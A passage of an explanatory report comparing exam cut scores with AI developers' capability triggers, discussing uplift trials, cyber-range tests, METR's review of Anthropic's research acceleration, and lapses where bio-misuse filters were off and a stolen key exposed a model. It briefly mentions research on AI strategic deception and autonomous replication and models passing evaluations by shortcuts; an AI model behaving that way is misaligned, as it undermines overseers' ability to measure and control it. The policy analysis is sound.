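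(1,200 × 0.20 × $5 million) − $500 million = $700 million

If the developer will accept at most $600 million of extra harm a year, the trigger is five networks, because a model that breaks into four adds only $580 million. The table shows what happens if only the estimated number of attacks changes.

| Attacks a year with AI | Extra harm at three networks | Extra harm at six networks | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
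| 1,000 | $300 million | $600 million | 7 networks |
| 1,200 | $460 million | $820 million | 5 networks |
| 1,500 | $700 million | $1,150 million | 3 networks |
| 2,000 | $1,100 million | $1,700 million | 1 network |

Doubling the number of attacks lowers the trigger from seven networks to one, and SaferAI's experts disagreed most about this kind of quantity. The trigger also depends on release conditions. If restricted access halved the extra harm in the 1,200-attack case, the trigger would rise from five networks to ten. A developer could therefore justify a lenient trigger by overestimating how well its access restrictions keep criminals out.

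### Minimum triggers for three kinds of risk

For cybersecurity, Anterola and colleagues propose that developers add safeguards once a model can complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, using a fixed amount of computing. No model had done this before 2026. That April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in six of ten.

To keep a single lucky run from deciding the result, they require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. But with the kind of interval they specify, one success is always enough to meet this requirement. One success in ten attempts gives a lower end of about 0.25 percent. A lower end above 5 percent would take three successes in ten.

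They also estimate that public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion of harm a year. The starting point, $500 billion of cybercrime a year without AI, comes from an outside estimate with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The researchers chose most of the other inputs themselves, and some of these choices greatly affect the result. For example, they counted only the attacks that AI adds. If existing criminals in the three less sophisticated of their five tiers also achieved the success rates assumed for AI-assisted attacks, the same inputs would give about $164 billion for those tiers alone. The researchers also do not reconcile their two estimates of how often an attempt to take over a company's network succeeds, which are 60 percent from the simulated attack and 8.4 percent from multiplying the chances of success at each step.

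The researchers stress that their proposed trigger doesn't depend on the dollar figure, and that figure points to a much lower trigger. The calculation gives $49.9 billion of extra harm, mostly from phishing and other simple crimes, even for models that never complete the simulated attack. The researchers' reference point for unacceptable harm is $1 billion. The first completed attack is easy to check and hard to dispute, like a gap in the distribution of exam scores, but that doesn't make models below it acceptably safe.

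For biological weapons, they conclude that nobody can yet defend a minimum trigger. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that there is almost nothing to check a model against, whereas breach reports and simulated networks can be used to correct a bad estimate about hacking. Existing tests also provide the most evidence about the stages where attackers need information, and little about the physical, hands-on stages that now hold them back. Experts would have to estimate how much AI helps at those stages.

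In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15 to 1.0 percent if AI enabled another 10 percent of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helped with planning an attack. But his 90 percent range for the higher figure runs from 0.15 to 13 percent. A regulator with a limit of 0.5 percent could not tell from this whether such a capability exceeded the limit, so the estimate does little to weaken the conclusion that the evidence can't yet support a trigger.

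For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues propose a trigger based on the rate of AI progress, without estimating harm. The trigger is met when AI progresses at least five times faster than its earlier trend for at least three months. This combines Anthropic's rule, a doubled rate for a year, with OpenAI's, a fivefold rate for "several months". A doubled rate for a year produces one extra year of progress, and so does a fivefold rate for three months, because (5 − 1) × 3/12 = 1.

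The two rules match only in that case. Progress at four times the trend for a year would yield three extra years of progress, which far exceeds Anthropic's rule but would never meet the proposed one. If "several months" means six, OpenAI's rule requires two extra years. The researchers calculate that Anthropic's progress up to Mythos Preview was 2.66 times the earlier trend over about four months. This falls short of their trigger but would satisfy the rate in Anthropic's rule if it lasted a year and AI were plausibly responsible.

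### Whether companies disagree or ask different questions

The comparison by Anterola and colleagues covers several triggers at the three largest developers:

| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, lower trigger | None | Enough help with major attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Removes existing obstacles to carrying out attacks on a larger scale |
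| Biology, lower trigger | Significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds | Help to people with low to medium resources that adds expected harm "at severe scale" | Meaningful help to novices, compared with the tools of 2021 |
| AI research, trigger for faster progress | Twice the rate of progress over a year | Progress "substantially accelerating" | Five times the rate of progress for several months |

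Companies' triggers can differ without anyone having made a mistake, which is not true of two standard-setting methods applied to the same performance standard. For example, if defenders used AI to stop automated attacks, a model could reach OpenAI's cybersecurity trigger but not Google DeepMind's.

The biology triggers are more alike, but the baseline still matters, because a model will seem more helpful compared with the tools of 2021 than with the free AI models of 2026. Anthropic's and OpenAI's AI-research triggers come closest to a real disagreement, since both concern the pace of progress and differ mainly in how much acceleration is too much. Neither company has published a panel's estimates to support its figure.

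Companies could test how much these differences in wording matter by having their safety staff judge the same model from the same test results, much as British medical schools set passing scores for a common set of questions. If they all decided that the model needed safeguards, the differences would matter little for that model. If they disagreed, each company could check whether the others had read the evidence differently or applied a different standard.

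Agreement between companies would need to be interpreted carefully, however. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure their own risk relative to their competitors', so their triggers could become more alike because the companies had relaxed them together.

### When panels and models share assumptions

Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed Righetti's model. Their median estimates were 0.1 percent without the AI capability and 0.6 percent with it, close to his own. But their estimates aren't fully independent of his, because they had read his report and were filling in the parameters of his model. He also co-wrote the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, so its similar results aren't fully independent either. In cybersecurity, Anterola and colleagues took their figures for each step of a network takeover from SaferAI's ransomware study. If those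 figures are wrong, both projects will be wrong in the same direction.

Experiments with simulated panels suggest how easily this can happen. Lorenz and Fritz gave AI models different professional backgrounds, such as malware analyst or compliance officer, and had them estimate risks in rounds. When the same model played all the experts, their first estimates differed by 2.4 percentage points, and feedback between rounds reduced this to 0.5. When different models played the same expert, their estimates differed by 4.8 points at first and 4.4 after feedback. Feedback therefore produced agreement mainly among experts who shared a source of knowledge. Human experts are more varied than copies of one model, but those who attend the same workshops and read the same reports may have the same problem to a lesser degree.

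Panels of simulated experts can make the same mistake even when they use different models, if the wording of the question encourages it. Lorenz and Fritz asked how much money a successful ransomware attack would bring in when the victim pays. The briefing also gave the share of victims who pay, and in each of two panels built on different companies' models, four of the five simulated experts wrongly multiplied the payment by that share. Rewording the question brought their estimates much closer to those of human experts.

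The choice of evidence can matter as much as the wording. In *AgentStripes*, Naik, Poudel and colleagues (2026) had AI judges rate how well developers had engineered 30 AI agents. When the judges saw the same evidence again, 27 of the 30 ratings stayed the same. When they saw a different selection of evidence, only 11 of 22 stayed the same. A second panel that receives the developer's original briefing might therefore make the first panel's result look more reliable than it is.

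Panels are still useful despite these limits on what their agreement can prove. When panels with the same briefing disagree, the briefing can't be the cause, so the disagreement is good evidence that the trigger depends on who was on the panel. Some of the panelists' beliefs can also be tested. Superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists all overestimated how much AI would help novices in a 2025 laboratory trial, which is a reason to doubt a belief that most of them shared.

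### What a developer could file

A developer could learn a good deal from three panels of eight or nine people that don't confer with each other. The developer should recruit only one of the panels. A government institute could recruit the second and a group critical of the company the third, and each organiser would write its own briefing from the same test results. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes SaferAI's procedure, in which experts practise forecasting, estimate alone, discuss their answers and then estimate again. The developer should publish the estimates from before and after the discussion.

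This would take time. SaferAI found that a full set of estimates requires weeks or months of experts' attention. A simulated panel can be used beforehand to find badly worded questions with little effort, but it shouldn't count as one of the three.

The developer would then run each panel's estimates through the same risk model and publish the resulting triggers. In the hospital example, suppose the panels agree on everything except the number of attacks with AI, which they put at 1,100, 1,250 and 1,600. The triggers would then be six, four and two networks, respectively. Averaging the three estimates would give a trigger of four, but the developer should report the whole range and what it assumed about access to the AI model. It could still choose six if it explained why it trusted the panel that expected the fewest attacks.

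## Trials and independent measurements as evidence for an AI trigger

How many attacks an AI model would lead to is a factual question, so when panels disagree about it, trials, independent tests and records of real misuse can sometimes show which panel is closer to the truth.

Most published evidence about AI triggers helps to establish whether a particular model has reached a trigger, much as a blood test shows whether a driver is over the legal alcohol limit. It is much less useful for deciding whether the trigger is in the right place.

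### Uplift trials in biology

An uplift trial compares how well people do a task with and without an AI model's help. Anthropic ran one before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Participants had up to two days to plan how someone might acquire a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others also had a Claude model without safeguards. According to Anthropic's report on Opus 4, plans averaged 25 percent in the internet-only group, 42 percent with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, and 63 percent with Opus 4.

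Anthropic's threat analysis treated a fivefold improvement as a significant additional risk and an improvement of up to 2.8 times as acceptable. Opus 4 produced a 2.53-fold improvement. Anthropic still added stronger safeguards as a precaution, because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them.

Developers rarely give figures like these, but the trial was too imprecise for them to be of much use. Anthropic reported a margin of 13 points around the averages of both the internet group and the Opus 4 group. Even if this margin is only the spread among participants rather than the uncertainty of the average, a trial with ten people in each group would have a 95 percent interval for the improvement of about 1.8 to 3.6 times. The true improvement could easily be above or below 2.8 times.

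The multiple also depends on the marking scheme. If the graders had added ten points for things everyone knew, the same plans would have earned 35 and 73 points, and the improvement would have fallen to 2.1 times. A cutoff of 2.8 is therefore meaningful only for one marking scheme. McCaslin and colleagues cite this trial as an example of a test that is valuable but may be of limited use if third parties cannot scrutinise the method.

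In a much larger trial in 2025, the research organisation Active Site randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the AI models of the time. They had eight weeks to attempt a series of tasks in a real laboratory. In the results, published in February 2026, 5.2 percent of the AI group (4 of 77) completed all the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of the internet group (5 of 76). The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and a later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated its success rate at 1.4 times the internet group's (95 percent interval 0.74 to 2.62).

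The same month, researchers from Scale AI, SecureBio and elsewhere reported a trial in which novices answered biology questions at a computer. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87).

### When desk-based and laboratory results differ

These results are compatible, because a novice may get much better answers with AI and still lack the practice that laboratory work requires. If hands-on skill is the main barrier to making a weapon, a developer that relies on desk-based tests will add safeguards earlier than it needs to. But if the people it worries about already have the skill and lack a workable plan, poor results from novices in a laboratory don't justify delaying safeguards.

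The laboratory trial is also weaker evidence of safety than it may seem, because only four people finished with AI and five without it. A rough 95 percent interval for the ratio of the two completion rates runs from 0.2 to 2.8, so AI could have more than doubled the chance of finishing. A trial would need about 360 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an increase from 6 to 12 percent. The trial also used models from mid-2025.

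A sensible rule would let a low desk-based score rule out a dangerous capability and have a high score lead to a laboratory trial. The developer would keep the safeguards on while waiting for the results, since the laboratory work alone may take months.

Neither kind of trial fits Anthropic's current trigger for new biological weapons very well. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's August risk report, the company's models may significantly help the relevant attackers but do not "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Comparing people with and without AI can support the claim that the models help, but testing for substitution requires a third group that works with a specialist instead. Suppose that, on a harmless task of similar difficulty, 20 percent of unaided teams succeed, 45 percent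 succeed with AI and 70 percent succeed with a specialist. The AI would more than double the success rate but be a poor substitute for the specialist.

### How fast Anthropic's research is speeding up

Trials become harder to run when people no longer want to work without AI. In 2025 METR randomly decided, task by task, whether 16 experienced programmers could use AI, and found that they took 19 percent longer with it. When METR repeated the trial, returning programmers took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. METR (2026) warned that this estimate probably understated the benefit, because programmers were withholding tasks they expected AI to help with most. METR attributed the withholding mainly to their higher expectations of AI, although it had also cut their pay from $150 to $50 an hour.

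For Anthropic's AI-research trigger, METR therefore looked at how fast the company's models were improving. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough outside check of a capability trigger so far. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test results, computing, staffing and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models.

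METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's combined index of test scores, progress was 1.9 times as fast (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI.

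Anthropic's trigger is a doubling, so 1.9 falls just short if the best estimate must be at least 2. If the trigger is reached whenever a doubling can't be ruled out, Anthropic had comfortably reached it. The ratio depends on the baseline too. Zinner explains that the policy also compares the current pace with the fastest extended progress Anthropic made without significant help from AI. If the index rose by 10 points a year in METR's base period and rises by 19 now, progress is 1.9 times as fast. But if it once rose by 12 points a year without such help, the ratio is only 1.6.

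The public version of Anthropic's August risk report described the speed-up from AI as significant but short of a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) contrasts this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". It is hard to disagree, because although both versions are technically correct, a reader of the public one would have expected Anthropic to have more time.

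Five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic announced that it had met the trigger. METR's findings make this decision more credible, but they don't confirm the forecast behind it. METR had seen forecasts for future models but could not publish them. It reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. It also warns that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

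The people closest to the data disagreed too. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not reached the trigger by 15 July. But Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), read the November assessment as showing that Anthropic had already crossed it.

None of this explains why the trigger should be a doubling, but another of METR's findings helps. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but says it is plausible that they had already crossed the "early warning threshold". If both judgements are right, a doubling comes before serious danger, as an early warning should, though how long before is unknown.

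METR could learn more about where the trigger should be by measuring something that gets worse as research speeds up, such as how long faults go unnoticed. If progress is twice as fast as before, a fault that goes unnoticed for eleven months remains through 22 months' worth of progress at the old pace. A company that found these delays growing when research ran at 1.5 times the old pace would have a reason to lower its trigger.

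### The UK's hardest cyber range

The British government's AI Security Institute tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. Its hardest range, Zero Energy, represents a company with fairly strong defences. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run, without human help, whereas the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports 12 successes in 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 in 11 for GPT-6 Astra, whose twelfth run ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure problem.

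The AI Security Institute says that the result on the Zero Energy cyber range supports OpenAI's Critical rating for both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the range as a network whose security design had passed a review. Nobody deliberately planted a route into it, so the models had to find one that the designers did not know about. This is close to the new kind of attack on a well-defended target that OpenAI's trigger describes. On many other ranges, the designers plant a series of flaws for the model to find, so success shows only that the model can follow a planted route.

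Twelve successes in twelve runs put the model's success rate on this network above about 74 percent, using a 95 percent interval. But all twelve runs were on the same network, like a candidate answering the same exam question twelve times. A model that could always break into half of all such networks and never into the others would have an even chance of a perfect score on one chosen at random. OpenAI's other criterion for Critical involves "many" critical systems, so evidence for it would have to come from many networks.

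The test also differed from a real attack. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching, that a setup error gave the model a head start, and that the institute had switched off the model's safeguards. The institute was right to switch them off, because the trigger concerns what the model can do, not what OpenAI lets it do. The missing defenders and the setup error are better reasons for caution.

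Records of each run can show how much such an error mattered. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues argue more generally for examining these records. A model may pass by taking a shortcut, or fail only because it lacked a tool or refused the task, and a pass-or-fail score doesn't show which happened. On one airline customer-service benchmark, they found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had led testers to underestimate by nearly half how consistently the best models could succeed.

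The contrast with GPT-5.6 Sol also offers a little evidence about where the trigger should be. OpenAI had rated Sol High and the two Astra models Critical, and Sol never broke into this network while the Astra models always did. The trigger therefore separates models that really differ. But a somewhat higher or lower trigger would have separated them just as well, because the institute tested no model in between. The institute also measured break-ins rather than harm.

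### Harm that safeguards hide

Comparing the harm caused by models just above and just below a trigger would help show whether it is in the right place, but developers add safeguards above the trigger, and the harm these prevent is never observed. Suppose a model above the trigger leads to two serious incidents in a year. If its safeguards stop half of all attempts, there would have been four incidents without them, and if they stop 99 percent, there would have been 200. The same incident count could therefore make the trigger look unnecessary or essential, depending on how well the safeguards work.

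Catastrophes are also too rare for counting them to reveal much about risk. The Forecasting Research Institute estimates the risk of a major human-caused epidemic at 0.3 percent a year, rising to 1.5 percent once AI matches the best virologists. The chance of ten years without such an epidemic is 97 percent at the lower rate and 86 percent at the higher. Ten years without one would therefore be almost no evidence against a fivefold increase in risk, and a regulator would have to wait the full decade for that evidence.

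Better experiments may not supply the missing evidence. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of properties such as strategic deception and autonomous replication. Three of the researchers independently rated how well each study's findings would carry over to real use, and no study received the top rating. The team thinks responsible researchers may never be able to run a realistic enough test of the most dangerous properties, and warns that the worst incidents might go undetected after release. The studies covered models only up to mid-2025, but a realistic test of an AI escaping human control is no safer to run on newer models.

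### Incidents and near misses

When a safeguard fails, researchers can temporarily observe what happens without it. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological misuse did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and converse with its models. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic had added the filters because it could not rule out that its models were dangerous without them. The lapse accidentally created a group of users without the safeguard, which researchers normally lack.

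Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search the conversations, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from people whose job was to probe the model for weaknesses, and 62 came from neither group. Staff read those 62 and 30 of the others and found no clearly concerning misuse.

This is reassuring, but less so than a reader might think from the figure of 133 million exchanges. If a fraction p of users would misuse a model, the chance of finding none among n users is about e^(−np), which falls to 5 percent when np is 3. Finding none among 50,000 people is therefore compatible with a true rate of 3 in 50,000, or 600 people among ten million users. The calculation also assumes that the search missed nobody and that contractors resemble the public, though most people who want a weapon would not take a job rating chatbot answers. Anthropic concedes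 that a determined attacker could probably have gotten hired.

The episode is more useful as evidence about safeguards. Nobody noticed the gap for eleven months, and the fault that disabled the filters also disabled the logs that would have revealed it. Anthropic concluded that similar problems were more likely than it had thought. In a separate incident, contractors used a stolen access key to reach Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, which was exposed without the biological filters for about two weeks. Near misses like these are a reason to set a trigger lower, because safeguards may fail unnoticed and a lower trigger leaves more time to fix them before a model becomes dangerous.

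Records of deliberate misuse are harder to interpret. Anthropic (2026) described operations that it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and only one involved its strongest classes of model. This doesn't show that the stronger models are safer, because fewer people may use them. Suppose a company finds 100 cases among 50 million users of its ordinary models and one case among 200,000 users of its strongest. The strongest model has the higher rate, at five cases per million users compared with two.

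The cases may not be misuse. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reports five cases of biological research in which Anthropic banned the accounts. According to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, the company was uncertain of the scientists' aims. One wanted help with a grant application for a kind of research that can lead to vaccines and to more dangerous viruses. The number of biological incidents could be five or zero, depending on how one classifies such people.

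Incident records should work better for cyberattacks, which happen often enough to be counted and which victims often notice. Investigators still have to determine whether the attackers used AI and whether they would have succeeded without it.

### Comparing successive models

Researchers can learn more about where to set a trigger by testing several models of increasing ability in one trial. Anthropic's 2025 trial did this on a small scale, and planning scores improved 1.7 times with Sonnet 4 and 2.5 times with Opus 4. Two models are too few to reveal a jump in scores, however, and planning is only an indirect measure of the danger.

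The figures below are invented. They show how a laboratory trial of harmless tasks could test the two multiples that Anthropic used.

| Model | Improvement in planning scores | Novices who finish the laboratory tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 6% |
| First | 1.7 times | 6% |
| Second | 2.5 times | 7% |
| Third | 3.5 times | 18% |
| Fourth | 5 times | 21% |

Practical success jumps between the second and third models. A cutoff of 5 would be too high, because it would not trigger safeguards for the third model, which helps novices almost as much as the fourth. A cutoff of 2.8 would trigger them. If success rose by four points with each model, the trial would rule out far fewer cutoffs, and the choice would depend mostly on how much risk people accept.

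The researchers should assign people to the old and new models at the same time, because trials from different years would differ in other ways. They could then drop the group without AI, which METR's experience with programmers suggests will be increasingly hard to recruit. They would need about 140 people per model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the jump from 7 to 18 percent. Four models would therefore take about 560 people, which is large for a trial in this field but small for one in medicine.

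A developer could also stage access to a model, releasing it to vetted organisations in a random order and comparing those that have it with those still waiting. For a cyber model, the developer could count the serious flaws each organisation finds in its own systems. This would measure the model's ability in real conditions. But vetted organisations are not trying to hurt anyone, so the developer would still have to estimate what criminals would do with the same ability.

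### What a regulator could request

The EU's AI Act gives the AI Office powers to request documents from developers of general-purpose models and to evaluate the models itself. Any regulator with similar powers could start with the evidence that METR saw and could not publish. The regulator could say whether that evidence supports Anthropic's forecast without releasing it. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them. Regulators should insist on at least the same right for every outside reviewer.

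Before the next assessment, the regulator should ask the developer how it will treat an uncertain result. A rule such as "we will act if the upper end of the interval is above 2" would have settled the argument over 1.9. For cyber tests, the regulator should ask for full records of each run and results from perhaps ten networks, some with active defenders. Incident reports should cover how many users there were, which safeguards were working and how the company searched for misuse.

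Laboratory trials are too slow and expensive for each developer to run alone, and no developer has much reason to pay for a trial whose results might count against its own model. The regulator could have several companies fund a shared trial under an independent body and require them to keep their older models available for comparison.

It should also ask for all these results on the strongest model that the developer judged to be below the trigger. Developers naturally study the models that worry them most, but if the trigger is too high, the first evidence of that will come from a model they have already cleared.

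## When a cut score or an AI trigger must be set again

Evidence that a cut score or trigger is wrong is useful only if someone then changes it. Testing programmes regularly revisit their cut scores, in three separate tasks. Equating adjusts the cut score on each new version of a test so that passing takes the same ability as before. A review checks whether that is still the right level of ability to require. Resetting raises or lowers that level.

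Equating, even when done well, preserves any error in the original standard. If the original panel asked too little of new nurses, a board that equates carefully will repeat the mistake on every later version of the exam.

### A harder test with the same cut score

Suppose a nursing board has a cut score of 70 on a 100-question exam. Candidates average 76, with a standard deviation of 12, so 69 percent pass. The following year's exam has new questions, and the average falls to 72. With the same cut score, only 57 percent pass. Either the questions are harder or the candidates are weaker, and the board can't tell which from the total scores.

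The board can find out by repeating 20 of the old questions in the new exam. Last year's candidates answered 15 of them correctly on average. The table shows two possible results for this year's candidates.

| | The questions are harder | The candidates are weaker |
|---|---|---|
| Average on the 20 repeated questions | 15 | 14 |
| Average on the whole exam | 72 | 72 |
| Pass rate if the cut score stays at 70 | 57% | 57% |
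| Equated cut score | 66 | 71 |
| Pass rate with the equated cut score | 69% | 53% |

If this year's candidates also average 15, they are as able as last year's, so the new exam is four points harder and the cut score should be 66. Keeping it at 70 would raise the standard without a decision to do so, because a 70 on the new exam is equivalent to a 74 on the old one. If they average 14, they are less able than last year's candidates. They have lost one question in twenty, or about five points on a 100-question exam, but their total fell by only four. The new exam is therefore about a point easier, so the cut score should be 71 and more candidates should fail.

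This works only while the repeated questions stay secret. Suppose candidates had memorised some leaked answers and averaged 17 on the repeated questions but still 76 overall. The board would conclude that much stronger candidates had taken a much harder exam, and would lower the cut score to about 60.

Kane and Kane's conditions for an acceptable standard include that it be consistent across people and occasions and that it be set at an appropriate level. Equating can't establish that the level is appropriate.

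### How licensing boards review their standards

The National Council of State Boards of Nursing (NCSBN) reviews the passing standards for the American nursing licence exams every three years, because nursing practice changes. A computer chooses different questions for each candidate, so NCSBN can't use a percentage of correct answers as its cut score. Instead, it places candidates and questions on one scale, in units called logits, where

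chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

The passing standard for registered nurses is 0.00 logits. A candidate exactly at the standard has a 50 percent chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 73 percent chance of correctly answering one of difficulty −1. The scoring accounts for the difficulty of every question, which serves the same purpose as equating.

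NCSBN's *Passing Standard* lists four kinds of evidence for a review: a judging panel's recommendation, the record of standards and results since 1994, an annual survey of employers and educators about new nurses' competence, and the academic readiness of high school graduates interested in nursing. Academic readiness can help explain a change in the pass rate, but it would be a poor reason to change the standard, since patients need the same care however well schools have prepared their nurses.

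NCSBN also adjusts the panel's result statistically. *Re-Evaluating the NCLEX-RN Passing Standard* (O'Neill, Marks and Reynolds, 2005) used the Beuk compromise, in which judges state both the score they would require and the pass rate they expect. If the two conflict, the method sets a cut score in between, closer to whichever the judges agreed about more.

After studies in 2025, NCSBN's board kept both standards for another three years, effective with the new test plans on 1 April 2026. The standard is 0.00 logits for registered nurses and −0.18 logits for practical nurses, who take a separate exam (NCSBN, 2026).

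The management committee of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) usually reviews the passing standard for each part of the exam every three to four years. USMLE's *Change to Step 2 CK Passing Standard Begins July 1, 2025* (2025) announced that the passing score for the second part's test of clinical knowledge would rise from 214 to 218. The committee had considered recommendations from independent panels that met in March and April, surveys of groups such as residency directors and examinees, trends in performance, and the precision of the scores. Six months earlier, the committee had considered the same kinds of evidence for the first part and left its standard unchanged (USMLE, 2024).

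The different outcomes suggest the reviews are more than a formality. But the 2025 announcement omits the panels' recommendations, so a candidate who scored 216 can't tell why 218 was a better choice than 215.

### When a review can't wait

A fixed interval suits slow changes. A board should review its standard early if:

- the work changes, for instance because hospitals send patients home sooner and new nurses have to judge who is ready to leave;
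- a different group of people starts taking the exam, such as many more candidates who trained abroad;
- the exam's content changes, so that an old score no longer describes the same skills;
- the pass rate moves sharply and nobody can explain it.

The passing standard for the registered nurse exam stayed the same from 2022 to 2025, but pass rates changed a lot. Becker's Hospital Review's *What's new to NCLEX* reports that the rate among first-time candidates educated in the United States rose from 79.9 percent in 2022 to 88.6 percent in 2023. NCSBN had redesigned the exam in April 2023 to put more weight on clinical judgement. The rate then reached 91.2 percent in 2024 and fell to 86.7 percent in 2025. Nearly four months before anyone took the redesigned exam, NCSBN (2022) announced that it would keep the standard, so the board couldn't have known how candidates would do.

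With almost 193,000 such candidates in 2025, chance would move the pass rate by only about a tenth of a point, so it can't explain the drop of 4.5 points. Pearson, which delivers the exam, regards the change as within expected variation and points to candidates' demographics and changes in testing patterns. It may be right, but these figures already exclude the obvious explanations, people retaking the exam and people trained abroad. NCSBN could check whether its older questions are still as difficult as before. If they are, the 2025 candidates were probably weaker, and lowering the standard to restore the pass rate would be a mistake.

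### A new bar exam with the old standard

Boards can't strictly equate two exams that test different things. American states have this problem with the NextGen Uniform Bar Examination, which they began giving in July 2026. NCBE (2026), which produces the exam, expected ten jurisdictions to take part in the first sitting and 50 to have adopted it by July 2028.

NCBE's *Guidance Brief on the Recommended NextGen UBE Passing Score Range* (2025) recommends a passing score between 610 and 620, on a scale from 500 to 750, though each state still chooses its own. Old passing scores from 260 to 270 go up by 350 points, so New York's 266 would become 616.

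NCBE compared the scores of people who took both the July 2024 bar exam and a prototype of the new one. It also trained more than 80 panelists from 43 jurisdictions for two days, collected their judgements, and modelled the pass rates that different scores would produce. An advisory panel then reviewed all this evidence, and NCBE's board approved the range.

The brief doesn't report what range the 80 panelists' judgements alone would have supported. According to ABA Journal, the advisory panel considered a range that NCBE's testing specialists had matched to the old passing scores, so the close fit between the old and new ranges is weak evidence that the old standard was right. NCBE has mostly carried the old standard over, which is fair to candidates who graduate in the year of the switch.

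Even when scores on the two exams match well, the same people won't necessarily pass both. The law professor Deborah Merritt, whom ABA Journal also cites, stresses that the exams focus on different mixes of knowledge and skills. Suppose scores on the two exams correlate at 0.8 and half of candidates pass each. About one in five of those who pass the old exam would then fail the new one, and an equal number would fail the old exam but pass the new one. The pass rate would stay the same, but the change of exam would deny a licence to a tenth of all candidates and give one to another tenth. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the new skills matter more to clients.

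The switch has also changed the old standard. FindLaw reports that Washington's supreme court lowered the state's passing score on the old exam by six points, to create "parity" with the new one. The court applied the change to everyone who had taken the exam since 2020.

### How an AI cutoff goes stale

A developer's operational cutoff can become wrong even if the trigger's wording stays the same. Suppose a developer decides in January that a model has reached the cyber trigger if it breaks into six of ten simulated networks, because the developer's judges expect such a model to succeed against most hospitals.

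By December, engineers may have better ways of drawing out a model's abilities. A model that managed four networks in January might now manage seven, so the earlier result would no longer show that it falls below the cutoff of six. Hospitals may also have fixed flaws that the simulated networks still contain. Success on six networks would then overstate the danger, so the cutoff would be too low. If attackers have found new methods instead, the cutoff may be too high. Stelling and colleagues point out that a change in threats can require new safeguards even if a model's capabilities stay constant.

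The test may also become too easy. When every new model breaks into all ten networks, the developer can't distinguish a model that barely reaches the trigger from one far beyond it. This is already a problem for the British government's hardest cyber range, which OpenAI's two Astra models took over in every completed run. The developer then needs harder networks with their own cutoff, for the same reason that a harder exam needs its own. The figures below are invented.

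| Model | Old networks it breaks into, out of ten | New networks it breaks into, out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0 |
| Second | 5 | 2 |
| Third | 6 | 3 |
| Fourth | 9 | 6 |

A cutoff of six on the old networks corresponds to three on the new ones. If the developer kept "six of ten", the third model would no longer reach the trigger, and only models as capable as the fourth would.

Matching two tests is easier with AI models than with people. NCBE had to find graduates willing to take a second bar exam. A developer can run the same model on both sets of networks as often as it likes, as long as it has kept its older models and kept the tests out of their training data.

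### What three developers have changed

Developers revise their frameworks much more often than boards review exams. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July 2026 and was the ninth version in less than three years.

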